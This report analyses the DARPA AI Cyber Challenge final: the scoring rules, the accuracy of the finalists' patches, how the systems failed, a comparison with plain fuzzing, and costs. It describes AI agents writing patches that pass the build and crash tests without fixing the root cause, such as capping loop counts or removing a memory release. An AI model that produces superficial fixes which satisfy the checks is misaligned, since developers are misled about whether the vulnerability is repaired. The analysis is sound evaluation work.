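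Checking the patches cost far more than generating them. Claude Code's patches cost $119.53 in model fees and MultiRetrieval's cost $221.69. Reading them took two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes for each of the 110 combinations of agent and vulnerability. If a developer has to read every patch that carefully, the automatic checks save less labour than the number of plausible patches suggests.

### How a plausible patch goes wrong

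Zhang and colleagues sort the errors into five types. For one of them, the wrong root cause, the infinite loops planted in the Java projects are a good example. Suppose a document contains a chain of records, each pointing to the next, and the program follows the chain like this:

```java
while (record != null) {
    read(record);
    record = record.next();
}
```

If the last record points back to the first, the loop never ends. A proper fix would track the records already read and stop when one came up again. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agents commonly put a fixed limit on the number of repetitions instead. With a limit of 10,000, the program finishes reading the malicious file in time and passes the tests, as long as none uses a longer document. But a user who opens a genuine document with 12,000 records loses the last 2,000. Some developers deliberately put fixed limits in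 parsers, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about some of these patches.

An incomplete fix blocks one route to the bug and leaves others open. The double free planted in systemd came from a function that released a block of memory but left the caller with its address, so the program could later release the block again. Some patches cleared the address in the code that had called the function. That stopped the known crash, but any other code that used the function still had the bug. More crashing inputs would expose such a patch only if one of them reached another caller through a harness.

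A patch with a functional deviation stops the attack but changes what the program does for ordinary users. One of the path traversals planted in Commons Compress used a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) to escape the folder where the user was unpacking an archive. The right repair was to check where each link led and refuse the dangerous ones. One patch instead changed the links' relative addresses to absolute ones. For example, if Ana unpacked an archive in `/home/ana/app` and it contained a link called `current` that pointed to `releases/2`, the patched program would store the link as `/home/ana/app/releases/2`. The link would break if she renamed the `app` folder, but a test that followed it straight after unpacking would pass.

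Crash tests cannot catch that mistake, because the program does not crash. Zhang and colleagues name ten vulnerabilities whose patches contained it, compared with six for wrong root causes and six for incomplete fixes. They give these as examples rather than a full count, so the ranking is only suggestive. In another case, a patch to the image library libavif gave pixels at the edge of a picture the wrong colours, because converting between colour formats depends on neighbouring pixels.

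A patch can also introduce a new bug. In systemd, one patch stopped the double free by removing a call that released memory, which caused a memory leak. This is a small version of the trick that DARPA banned, and the patch passed the build, the PoV and the functional tests. Zhang and colleagues also cite this systemd flaw under wrong root causes and incomplete fixes, so one planted bug led to three kinds of plausible but wrong patch.

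Finally, a patch can fail because the agent that wrote it does not understand the software's domain. A network packet often includes a field for its own length, but an attacker can set that field to any number. Wireshark also records how many bytes actually arrived. For one planted overflow in Wireshark, the agents' patches confused the two lengths. Suppose the field is set to 500 bytes but only 40 arrived. A check against 500 looks like a normal safety check, but it lets the program continue past the end of the real data. Both lengths are ordinary integers in the code, so an agent has to know which one to trust.

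### What the official accuracy figures measure

The finalists' official patch accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%. Subtracting these figures from 100% does not give rates comparable to the 38% and 46% above. DARPA's rules counted a patch as inaccurate if it did not apply, did not build or fixed no known vulnerability. Patches that failed only the functional tests counted as neither accurate nor inaccurate.

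When a team submitted several patches for a challenge, the organisers selected the smallest set that covered all the vulnerabilities the team had fixed. They preferred patches aimed at one flaw over broad ones, and later submissions over earlier ones. They counted the remaining patches as inaccurate, even if they were correct. A system that sent three good patches for one vulnerability would therefore have an official accuracy of 33%.

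| Team | Patches counted | Accurate patches | Official accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |

The first and last columns of figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the middle one is calculated from them. Repeated patches may explain much of the two lowest scores among the teams that submitted many patches. Sheng and colleagues report that their system allowed up to five patches for each vulnerability. Five correct patches for every vulnerability would give an official accuracy of 20%, close to the 23.3% the team received. Zhang and colleagues found that the invalid submissions from this team and from Theori came in bursts on one or two challenges, and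 they suspect that the systems wrote patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. That is consistent with repetition, but the published figures do not separate surplus patches from patches that did not work.

Official accuracy can also overstate how many patches are correct. A patch that stopped every variant and passed the tests but broke symbolic links would count as accurate unless a human reviewer noticed. Shellphish's 100% means only that all eleven of its patches fixed something and made the final selection. Reviewers may not have checked all eleven as closely as Zhang and colleagues' reviewers checked the agents' patches.

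Zhang and colleagues nevertheless compare the two measures. They write that the finalists also produced semantically incorrect patches, though mostly at lower rates than the two agents, and cite the official accuracy figures as support. The comparison does not hold, because the accuracy figures count surplus and failed patches against the finalists but miss errors that went unnoticed. The agents' figures leave out failed patches and give each agent three runs. A fair comparison would need two reviewers to read the finalists' 99 accurate patches as well, and Zhang and colleagues do not report doing this.

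Individual cases are better evidence that the finalists avoided some of the agents' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues count 16 vulnerabilities that at least one finalist repaired and neither agent did. They include the systemd double free and several flaws where the agents' patches changed the program's normal behaviour.

### Did extra checks help?

A competing system could not see its rivals' inputs, but it could test its own patches more thoroughly before submitting them. The finalists differed in how they did this:

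| Team | PoVs re-run before submission | Fuzzing after patching | Model reviews the patch | Official accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | All | No | Yes | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | Up to 15 per sanitizer | No | No | 79.2% |
| Theori | All | No | No | 31.7% |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | Up to 5 | Only without a PoV | Only without a PoV | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | Up to 20 per vulnerability | 5 minutes | Yes | 100% |
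| 42-b3yond-6ug | All | No | No | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | One | No | No | 33.3% |

Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems had adopted at least one of three techniques: testing against several PoVs, fuzzing after the patch, or having a language model reflect on the work. The table gives only weak support for this. Theori re-ran every PoV it had and still scored 31.7%. Nobody can say how much each check contributed, because there were only seven systems, several submitted only a handful of patches, and the score partly measures duplication. Zhang and colleagues attribute Shellphish's perfect score partly to strict filtering and partly to which challenges the system happened to patch. Switching one check on and off in the same system would have been a cleaner test, but the study did not do this.

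Testing a patch against several PoVs should catch the narrowest patches, such as the one that only blocks 20-byte inputs to `store_name`. A system can easily generate more PoVs by altering an input that already crashes the program, but they help less if all the inputs take the same path through the code.

Fuzzing after the patch is the only one of these checks that searches the patched program for new crashing inputs. Five minutes of it would be plenty to discover that 21 bytes still overflow `store_name`. In a program with several bugs, though, a new crash may be unrelated to the patch. Sheng and colleagues' system rejected a patch if fuzzing produced any new crash, so in shadowsocks-libev a correct patch for one of the five overflows could fail because the other four remained.

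The same system used fuzzing to test patches it had written without a PoV, since it had no crash to re-run. Sheng and colleagues report that the test lasted 60 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues report 25 seconds. Either length gives weak evidence, because the system tried such patches only after half the challenge's time had passed without its finding a PoV. If hours of searching had not crashed the original program, a patch that changed nothing would probably have passed a minute of fuzzing too.

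Review by a language model is the only check in the table that could recognise the broken symbolic links, because it does not depend on a crash. Team Atlanta's system used a model to judge whether a patch fixed the root cause, and Shellphish's used one to judge whether a patch was superficial or had side effects. The reviewing model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the patch, such as trusting the wrong packet length. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often these reviews were right.

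## How did the points and penalties shape what systems submitted?

A patch could earn three times as many points as a crashing input, early answers earned more than late ones, and a system lost a share of its points if many of its submissions were wrong. That share grew with the error rate but started small. A system could be wrong two times in five and lose less than 3% of its points, so it often made sense to submit a doubtful answer. Four of the seven finalists were careful anyway and lost almost nothing. The other three took more risks, and one of them, Theori, would have finished second without its 16.3-point penalty.

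### The formula

A team's total was the sum of its scores on the individual challenges. DARPA's scoring guide calculates the score for one challenge like this:

```
challenge score = AM × (PoV points + patch points + SARIF points + bundle points)

PoV points    = 2 × τ   for each vulnerability demonstrated
patch points  = 6 × τ   for each patch selected for scoring
SARIF points  = 1 × τ   for each correct verdict
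τ             = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × length of the window)
AM            = 1 − (1 − r)^4
r             = accurate submissions / (accurate + inaccurate submissions)
```

The time factor τ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0.5 at the deadline. The clock starts when the challenge opens or, for verdicts on a SARIF report, when the report arrives. The accuracy multiplier AM shrinks the whole score for a challenge if too many of the system's submissions on it were wrong.

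A bundle that correctly linked a PoV and a patch earned half their combined points. Linking a SARIF report as well added up to 3 points. If any link was wrong, the organisers subtracted the bundle's value instead of adding it.

Zhang and colleagues say the weights reflect how useful each type of submission is to a developer. A patch solves the problem, while a PoV only demonstrates it. Assessing static-analysis reports is useful but partly subjective, so it earned the fewest points. A correct bundle saves a developer from working out which reports belong together, while a wrong one wastes their time.

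### Scoring one vulnerability

Suppose a system has twelve hours to examine a program containing `store_name`, the function with the 16-byte buffer. It submits the 20-byte input after three hours, a good patch after six, and a bundle linking the two.

- When the PoV arrives, nine of the twelve hours remain, so τ = 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875 and the PoV earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points.
- When the patch arrives, six hours remain, so τ = 0.75 and the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points.
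- The bundle earns half of 1.75 + 4.5, which is 3.125 points.

The total is 9.375. If the system also sent two patches that fixed nothing, three of its five submissions were accurate, so r = 0.6 and the multiplier is 1 − 0.4^4 = 0.9744. The score then falls by about a quarter of a point, to 9.135.

A wrong bundle lowers the score much more. If the system had linked its PoV to a patch for a different bug, it would have lost 3.125 points instead of gaining them, and only two of its five submissions would have been accurate. Its score would have been 3.125 × 0.8704 = 2.72.

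In practice bundles were fairly safe, because every system wrote patches in response to particular PoVs, so the pairing was already clear. Zhang and colleagues count 91 correct bundles out of 99. Seven of the eight failures happened because the patch didn't work, and only one was a mismatch. A failed patch earns no points, so by the guide's formula a bundle containing one loses only half the value of its PoV. The seven teams earned 317 points from bundles, almost as many as the 358 they earned from PoVs.

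### Which mistakes counted

The organisers sorted submissions into three groups, and only the first two affected r.

| Submission | Accurate | Inaccurate | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV | One reproducible crash per vulnerability | No reproducible crash | Another crash from the same vulnerability, or a fault in the harness |
| Patch | Selected for scoring | Does not apply or build, fixes no known vulnerability, or is surplus | Fails a functional test |
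| SARIF verdict | The last one sent, if correct | Wrong, or replaced by a later verdict | |
| Bundle | Correct, one per vulnerability | Wrong or duplicate | |

A patch that failed a functional test incurred no penalty because DARPA expected systems, like programmers, to revise their patches after seeing which tests failed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers first checked whether a patch stopped any crash, and counted those that stopped none as inaccurate. A system therefore couldn't submit junk patches without penalty to learn about the hidden tests.

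A failed test still took time, and each hour of delay reduced a patch's score by a quarter of a point in a twelve-hour challenge and by half a point in a six-hour one.

### Did the multiplier stop brute force?

DARPA's guide says the multiplier should discourage "brute-force or oracle approaches", in which a system sends many guesses and relies on the judges to find the right one. It also says the multiplier should cancel any points gained from inaccurate submissions. The formula discourages very large numbers of guesses, but a system could still gain points overall by making a few.

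The formula raises the share of wrong submissions to the fourth power, so the multiplier barely changes while most submissions are right. A system with 90% accuracy keeps 99.99% of its points. At 50% it keeps 94%, at 20% it keeps 59%, and at 10% it keeps 34%.

To see what this does to a system's choices, take the PoV above, worth 1.75 points, and leave out the bundle. Suppose the system can write several different patches for the bug, each worth 4.5 points and each with an independent 50% chance of being right. At most one can score, and the rest count as inaccurate even if they work. The expected scores are:

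| Patches sent | Chance that at least one works | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.95 |
| 2 | 75% | 4.98 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 5.28 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 4.89 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 3.45 |

In this example, three patches score a third more than one, and ten score less than one. The fourth-placed system allowed up to five patches per vulnerability, which is more than the best number here but would still score higher than a single patch. The example assumes that the guesses are independent, which is optimistic because patches from the same model often share the same mistake. If they all fail together, sending more only lowers the score.

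The multiplier also applied to each challenge separately, and only bundles could score below zero, so a system with no points on a challenge could guess at patches there without losing points. If it sent ten patches at the last minute and one was right, it would earn 3 × 0.3439 = 1.03 points, compared with about 0.12 if it sent a hundred and one was right.

DARPA held back the crash tests on patches until after the deadline, so a system could not use the result of one guess to improve the next. This did more than the scoring to stop systems from using the judges as an oracle.

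According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers deliberately made the start of the curve lenient. They wanted to punish spam but tolerate a reasonable error rate, so that teams would try new techniques. The multiplier did that, although a few extra guesses were still worth making.

### Guessing in private

Systems did most of their guessing before they submitted anything to the judges, because each could run its own crash checks. Theori points out that a team's spending within its budget did not affect its score, so a wrong guess on the team's own machines wasted only time and computing power.

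To find a crash, most systems had a model write a Python script that generated an input. They then ran the input through the harness and let the model try again if it didn't cause a crash. Five systems also gave the model's attempts, including failures, to their fuzzers. An input that almost triggers a bug may need only a few changed bytes, which fuzzers are good at finding.

All seven systems used a similar loop to write patches. A model wrote a patch, and the system built the program, re-ran at least one PoV, and sent the model an error report if the patch failed. Most also ran the project's tests. 42-b3yond-6ug's system skipped them, which carried little scoring risk under rules that did not penalise functional failures. Once a patch passed, most systems compared it with their other patches before deciding whether to submit it.

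Team Atlanta could check that a patch was plausible but not that it was correct, which its paper *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* calls "partial verifiability". The team could therefore run several patching agents on one bug and keep a patch that passed the checks. Voting among the patches would not have worked, because two correct patches can look completely different.

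The multiplier therefore led teams to do much of their brute-force work on their own machines. It penalised mistakes that their private checks had missed, including patches that could still crash on a rival's input the team had not seen.

### What the teams chose to send

All seven systems submitted each new PoV as soon as they could, and most teams sent the bulk of their submissions in the first quarter of each challenge. Submitting another PoV for the same vulnerability could reduce the score, because the organisers counted only the last one. If the system in the worked example had sent another input for the same overflow at hour nine, its PoV would have earned 1.25 points instead of 1.75.

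Extra PoVs were also useful because any of them could make a rival's patch fail. Writing before the results, Trail of Bits said in *AIxCC finals* that its system tested PoVs against existing patches and submitted ones that might break other teams' patches. A team whose patch failed would lose the patch's points and some accuracy, while the team that submitted the PoV would lose at most a little of its time bonus. This suited the organisers, who wanted a varied pool of PoVs. Neither Trail of Bits nor Zhang and colleagues report how many patches failed because of such PoVs.

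Duplicate patches reduced accuracy, and DARPA published its final wording on duplicates only on 6 June 2025, twenty days before the scored round. In *Two-year Recap*, the competitor lkmidas complains of the "gamesmanship" this created. 42-b3yond-6ug added two components close to the deadline to handle duplicates. If the patch for each of two apparent bugs also stopped the other bug's crashes, the system treated the patches as duplicates and sent only one. Trail of Bits' system also grouped PoVs that one patch fixed, according to the company's *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*.

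Four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop all their known PoVs. Shellphish held its patches back for at least an hour to get a better set. That hour could lower each patch's score by up to half a point and the bundle's score by up to half that amount. In the worked example, submitting one surplus patch would have lost only 0.04 points, so waiting to avoid it was not worthwhile.

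The rules also gave systems a reason to avoid broad repairs. As DARPA's formula is written, a patch earns up to 6 points whether it fixes one vulnerability or several. Five patches for the five overflows in one shadowsocks-libev function could earn up to 30 points, while one patch for all five could earn only 6. The organisers wanted specific patches, but a maintainer would probably rather review one change to that function than five.

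Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta never sent a patch without a PoV, and Team Atlanta had switched off its system's ability to send patches without one to protect its accuracy. The three teams that sent such patches usually waited first in case a PoV turned up. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and considered how well its earlier patches had done.

| Team | Calculated a smallest set of patches | Patches without a PoV | Points lost to the multiplier | Share of score lost |
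|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Yes | Never | 0.4 | 0.1% |
| Trail of Bits | Yes | Never | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| Theori | No | After 45 minutes or more | 16.3 | 7.2% |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | No | After half the time | 13.5 | 8.1% |
| Shellphish | Yes | Never | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Yes | Never | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Lacrosse | No | 30 minutes before the deadline | 1.1 | 10.7% |

The teams split cleanly, but the results don't show whether speculative patches, duplicates or both caused the losses, because the three teams that sent patches without a PoV were also the three that did not calculate a smallest set of patches. Lacrosse's percentage also means little, because it submitted only three patches that counted.

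### Did Theori's gamble cost it second place?

Trail of Bits, which had heard Theori's interview but not seen its code, reported that Theori used a mathematical model to decide how many risks to take. Its system could submit up to two patches without a PoV for every patch it had confirmed with one. This looks sensible under the scoring formula. If the system submits an accurate PoV, patch and bundle for a confirmed bug, and both patches without a PoV are wrong, r is 3/5, as in the worked example, and the system loses only 2.6% of its score on that challenge.

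Theori's actual losses were larger because it made many other mistakes. Zhang and colleagues counted about 21 inaccurate PoVs out of its 55, and 43 inaccurate patches. The wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, so the multiplier could fall steeply on those.

Without the multiplier, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0. Trail of Bits instead finished ahead by 219.4 to 210.7 and won a prize twice as large. Theori would have kept second place if it had lost fewer than 7.6 points to the multiplier, a little under half its actual penalty.

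The speculative patches may still have been worth submitting. If Theori's three correct patches without a PoV all scored, they earned between 9 and about 17 points before the multiplier. The total penalty was 16.3 points, and much of it probably came from duplicates and failed PoVs. Without a breakdown of the penalty by type of mistake, it is unclear whether a more cautious Theori would have finished second or just earned fewer points.

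## What did the finalists find and fix, and how much could simpler tools do?

The seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43. Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzing on the same vulnerabilities in a laboratory and found 34. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzing missed, many of which can be triggered only by inputs that random changes rarely produce. No single team came close to 54. Several systems broke down during the round, so the final ranking does not reliably show which system was best at finding and fixing bugs.

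### Reconciling the counts

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the same results because it later corrected the total number of planted vulnerabilities from 70 to 63, leaving the other counts unchanged. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2025), the slides that programme manager Andrew Carney presented at the award ceremony, used the total of 70. News reports such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* (2025) repeated the percentages based on that total.

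| | Semifinal | Final, as announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

DARPA said in its correction that the competition administrator had reviewed the number, but it did not identify the seven vulnerabilities dropped from the count or explain why they were dropped. They may have been in the five challenges without harnesses, where no crash could score. That would explain why the number found stayed at 54, but nobody has confirmed it.

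DARPA's results page mislabels two figures. It refers to the final's "63 challenges", but 63 is the number of planted vulnerabilities. The final had 53 challenges, of which 48 counted. The page also gives 68% as the share of identified vulnerabilities that the teams patched, but the 43 they patched were 68% of all the planted vulnerabilities and 80% of the ones they found.

Sources also differ on the number of projects. Carney gives 28, while Zhang and colleagues give 24 because they leave out four projects that appeared only in unscored challenges. Trail of Bits (2025) counted 23, and it is unclear why.

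### What changed after the semifinal

The share of planted flaws that the systems found more than doubled in a year, from 37% to 86%. Better systems were probably part of the reason, but the organisers had changed almost everything else as well:

- The semifinal pooled the findings of nearly 40 systems. The final pooled those of the best seven, after their teams had spent a year and up to $2 million each improving them.
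- The five semifinal projects included the Linux kernel, which the organisers did not use again. The final's projects all used the format of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Before that, teams had to do a lot of separate engineering for each project.
- The semifinal ran in a restricted environment that the organisers controlled. Finalists ran their own cloud machines with much more freedom over how to use them.
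- Semifinal systems had to name the commit that introduced a bug, and could only patch bugs they had already triggered. The final dropped both requirements.
- The finalists had newer language models. Carney lists the three that each team used most, and they include Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, all released in the spring of 2025.

Nobody has run the semifinal systems on the final's challenges or the final systems on the semifinal's, so how much each change contributed to the gain is unknown. Pooling fewer systems should have lowered the combined total, if it had any effect. The other changes would mostly have raised it.

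Patching improved less than finding did. Systems patched 68% of the flaws they found in the semifinal and 80% in the final, so most of the extra patches came from finding more flaws. In the semifinal, DARPA counted eleven patched flaws in C and four in Java.

### The final scores

The table gives each team's points after the accuracy penalty, as reported by Zhang and colleagues. The second column is calculated from their submission counts and includes vulnerabilities that nobody had planted.

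| Team | Vulnerabilities shown by a PoV | PoV points | Patch points | SARIF points | Bundle points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 28 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
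| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Even if all 43 vulnerabilities Team Atlanta found had been planted, it would have found only 68% of the 63 planted ones. The 86% is the combined result of seven systems working on the same code, so a developer who installed one of them should expect a lower rate.

### Staying online

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori scored well early on, but Trail of Bits stopped gaining ground after phase 3 and Theori after phase 4. Team Atlanta scored in every phase and finished 173 points ahead of Trail of Bits. Most of its lead came from phase 3 onwards, when its closest rivals were failing.

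The likely trigger was a Wireshark challenge in phase 3. Wireshark has 47 harnesses, each about 20.9 gigabytes when compiled, so building them all needed about a terabyte of disk space. A system that did not delete old files or limit its builds could fill its disks and then fail on every other challenge too. Theori's logs also show its system making model calls for phase 1 challenges during phase 3, which suggests it was not clearing up finished work. These explanations are Zhang and colleagues' best guesses.

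Systems that kept running had faults too. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most PoV points, after Team Atlanta, but finished sixth, largely because a bug in how it submitted patches lost it most of its patch points. Shellphish misconfigured its language model budget and spent $2,900 of the $50,000 it was allowed. Team Atlanta's system failed silently on Apache POI, which contained seven of the 23 planted Java flaws.

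A high score shows that a system could do at least that much under competition conditions, but a low score could result from weak techniques, a full disk or an overcautious strategy. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to rank the systems by technical ability.

### What ordinary fuzzing found

To see how hard the planted flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues searched for them without a language model. They used parallel fuzzing, in which many copies of a fuzzer run at once and share any input that reaches new code. Each harness that could reach a planted flaw got 16 processor cores for up to six hours. They did this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it. The experiment used 8,906 hours of processor time, or about three days on a 128-core machine.

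| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Fuzzing found | 30 (75%) | 4 (17%) | 34 (54%) |
| Only the finalists found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Of the 54 flaws the finalists found, a fuzzer run in the laboratory found 32 and missed 22. Every finalist also ran fuzzers, so those 32 are weak evidence that language models helped. All seven systems missed two other flaws that the laboratory fuzzer found.

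Set-up problems caused many of the finalists' misses on flaws that fuzzing could find. One challenge from the image library libavif used FuzzTest, a framework that starts its own copy of the fuzzer, and this broke systems that expected the usual arrangement. PDFBox came with its own copy of Jazzer, which replaced the modified copy the systems had installed.

According to Zhang and colleagues, fuzzing did badly in Java because Java programs often expect structured input such as XML, many of the planted Java flaws exhaust time or memory, and OSS-Fuzz supplies poorer sample inputs for Java. DARPA reported that the finalists had similar success rates in C and Java. But the counts above imply a gap in finding flaws, since the finalists triggered 90% to 95% of the planted C flaws and 70% to 78% of the Java ones.

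The organisers deliberately made some of the flaws easy to find. Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd contained 21 of the 40 planted C flaws, and according to the organisers' notes, these projects were included to test patching and deduplication. Fuzzing could find most of these 21. About a third of all the flaws were in those three projects, so the 86% is an imperfect measure of how well AI finds bugs.

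The comparison is biased in both directions. The researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses that led to a planted flaw, while the finalists had to divide their machines among all 301. But the fuzzer ran for six hours, half the time the finalists' systems had for a full scan, and some teams had collected better starting inputs before the competition. Zhang and colleagues say that a longer run or a different fuzzer might find more than 34.

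The finalist 42-b3yond-6ug came fairly close to being a test of fuzzing under real conditions, and it found almost as many bugs as the winner, Team Atlanta. It built its search around fuzzing and program analysis, and used language models mainly to write starting inputs. It spent $1,100 on models and demonstrated 41 vulnerabilities, while Team Atlanta spent $29,400 and demonstrated 43. Plain fuzzing would probably have missed some of the 41, since six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that the laboratory fuzzer had missed.

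### Could simple tools have come third?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reliable system combining fuzzing with a basic repair agent would have finished in the top three. The scoring formula allows a rough check. If such a system submitted crashes for the 34 flaws early enough to earn 90% of full points, it would score 61 points for them. If its patches came later and earned 80% of full points, each repaired flaw would add 4.8 points for the patch and 3.3 for the bundle.

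To pass Theori's 210.7, the system would have to repair 19 of the 34 flaws, or 56%. In the laboratory, the better of the two repair agents fixed 52% of all the planted flaws, and the two agents combined fixed 57%. The claim is therefore plausible, but the margin is narrow. It is more likely to hold if the flaws that are easy to find are also easy to fix, as the five shadowsocks-libev overflows were. It also depends on Theori's total, which would presumably have been higher if Theori's system had kept working.

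This analysis has since been published at USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference, in August 2026. Its scripts and interview notes are archived, but other researchers cannot repeat the work in full until DARPA releases the competition data.

### A code change that decoded too late

Of the 22 flaws that only the finalists found, 15 were in delta-scan challenges. The code changes that contained planted flaws were only 163 to 1,407 lines long, so a language model could read a whole change at once and look for a mistake.

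One of these changes planted a path traversal in Commons Compress, the Java archive library. This simplified code shows the mistake:

```java
String safe = removeDotDot(name);           // deletes any ".." step
String path = URLDecoder.decode(safe, UTF_8);
Files.write(folder.resolve(path), contents);
```

URL encoding replaces a character with a percent sign and a number, so `%2e` stands for a full stop. If an archive contains an entry called `%2e%2e/notes.txt`, the first line deletes nothing because the name doesn't yet contain `..`. The second line then turns the name into `../notes.txt`, and the third writes the file one folder too high. The correct fix is to decode the name before removing the dots.

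A fuzzer has trouble here because it gets little sign that it is getting closer. Jazzer can guide it towards the decoy file's path, but the first line deletes any plain `../` it tries. The fuzzer would need to encode at least one of the two dots correctly and get the rest of the path right. A programmer can see the problem by reading the three lines in order, without running anything, and apparently the models could too.

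Other flaws in this group involved compressed data, text that had to match a pattern, or Unicode characters that the program converted to ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of the delta-scan finds. The evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the researchers did not run any system with its language model switched off, which would have settled the question. Trail of Bits, Theori and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain added little to basic fuzzing except language models, and all three found several flaws that the fuzzer missed. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug also had directed fuzzing, which steers the search towards chosen lines of code, but it found no delta-scan flaws that the other teams missed.

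### A form inside a PDF

One flaw was planted in PDFBox as a full-scan challenge, which meant the systems had no code change to show them where to look. PDF files can contain forms written in XFA, a format based on XML. The planted code read the XML without turning off references to outside addresses, so an attacker could make the program fetch data from one.

To trigger the flaw, an input has to be a PDF that PDFBox will open, and it has to have the right things nested inside it:

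1. The file's main index has to point to a form.
2. The form has to have an XFA entry that points to a block of XML.
3. The XML has to be well formed and define a name that refers to an outside address.
4. The XML has to use that name, so that the parser tries to fetch the address.

A fuzzer that starts from a PDF without a form would have to assemble all of this by changing bytes at random, and most changes would damage the file so that PDFBox never reached the XML. A language model has already learned the PDF format, and it can read the library's code to see which entries the file needs and then write a script that builds it.

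### A curl flaw that nobody triggered

All seven systems and the fuzzer missed two flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. To trigger one, an input had to produce the right bytes after curl decoded it from Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and decrypted it with AES, a standard cipher. The other involved simpler scrambling operations.

Suppose the faulty code runs only if the decrypted text starts with `GO`. A system has to work backwards, encrypting `GO` with the right key and settings and then encoding the result. If it gets any detail wrong, curl gets random-looking bytes and rejects the input. The crash oracle then reports only that nothing crashed, not which step was wrong. A fuzzer does no better, because changing one byte of the encrypted text scrambles a whole 16-byte block after decryption. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to errors that build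 up over several steps, and suggest giving models tools to check each step separately.

*AIxCC curl details* (2025), by curl's founder and lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes the six flaws that the organisers planted in curl. Three were in protocols that the organisers had invented and added to curl, including one called "totallyfineprotocl", and consisted of little more than using a memory address of zero. The two flaws that every system missed appear to have been among these three. If so, a person reading the code could spot them quickly, but to score a PoV a system had to build an input that got through the encryption first.

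Stenberg called the curl flaws "rather straight forward" and suspected that many modern tools could find them. He thought the next competition should be harder, though he had not looked closely at the flaws in other projects. He thought the teams' real difficulty must have been the number of other possible problems their tools reported. One commercial tool had recently reported more than 600 to the curl developers.

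Planted flaws can also look out of place. Zhang and colleagues describe three of them, in curl, systemd and Commons Compress, as backdoors in the style of a hacking contest, marked with the word "flag" and repaired by deleting the code. A language model could find such flaws from an odd protocol or a suspicious label without understanding the security problem, so success on them may not carry over to natural flaws, which developers do not label.

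### What the results cost

Carney's slides put the seven teams' total spending on the final at $359,000, including $82,000 for 1.9 million calls to language models. No team used its full allowance, and together they spent 38% of the $945,000 available. The individual figures add up to slightly less than Carney's total. The last column below shows each team's total spending per accurate patch, although the money also paid for finding bugs.

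| Team | Cloud computing | Language models | Total | Total per accurate patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | $1,600 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | $13,300 |
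| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

Trail of Bits and Theori look the most efficient, but their systems seem to have stopped doing useful work partway through, which may have lowered their costs. 42-b3yond-6ug looks the least efficient, mostly because of its submission bug.

The most widely quoted cost is about $152 per successful task. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* report (2025) presented it as the cost of a fix, but Carney's slides define a successful task as a PoV, a patch, a SARIF verdict or a bundle, so one repaired bug could count as three or four successful tasks.

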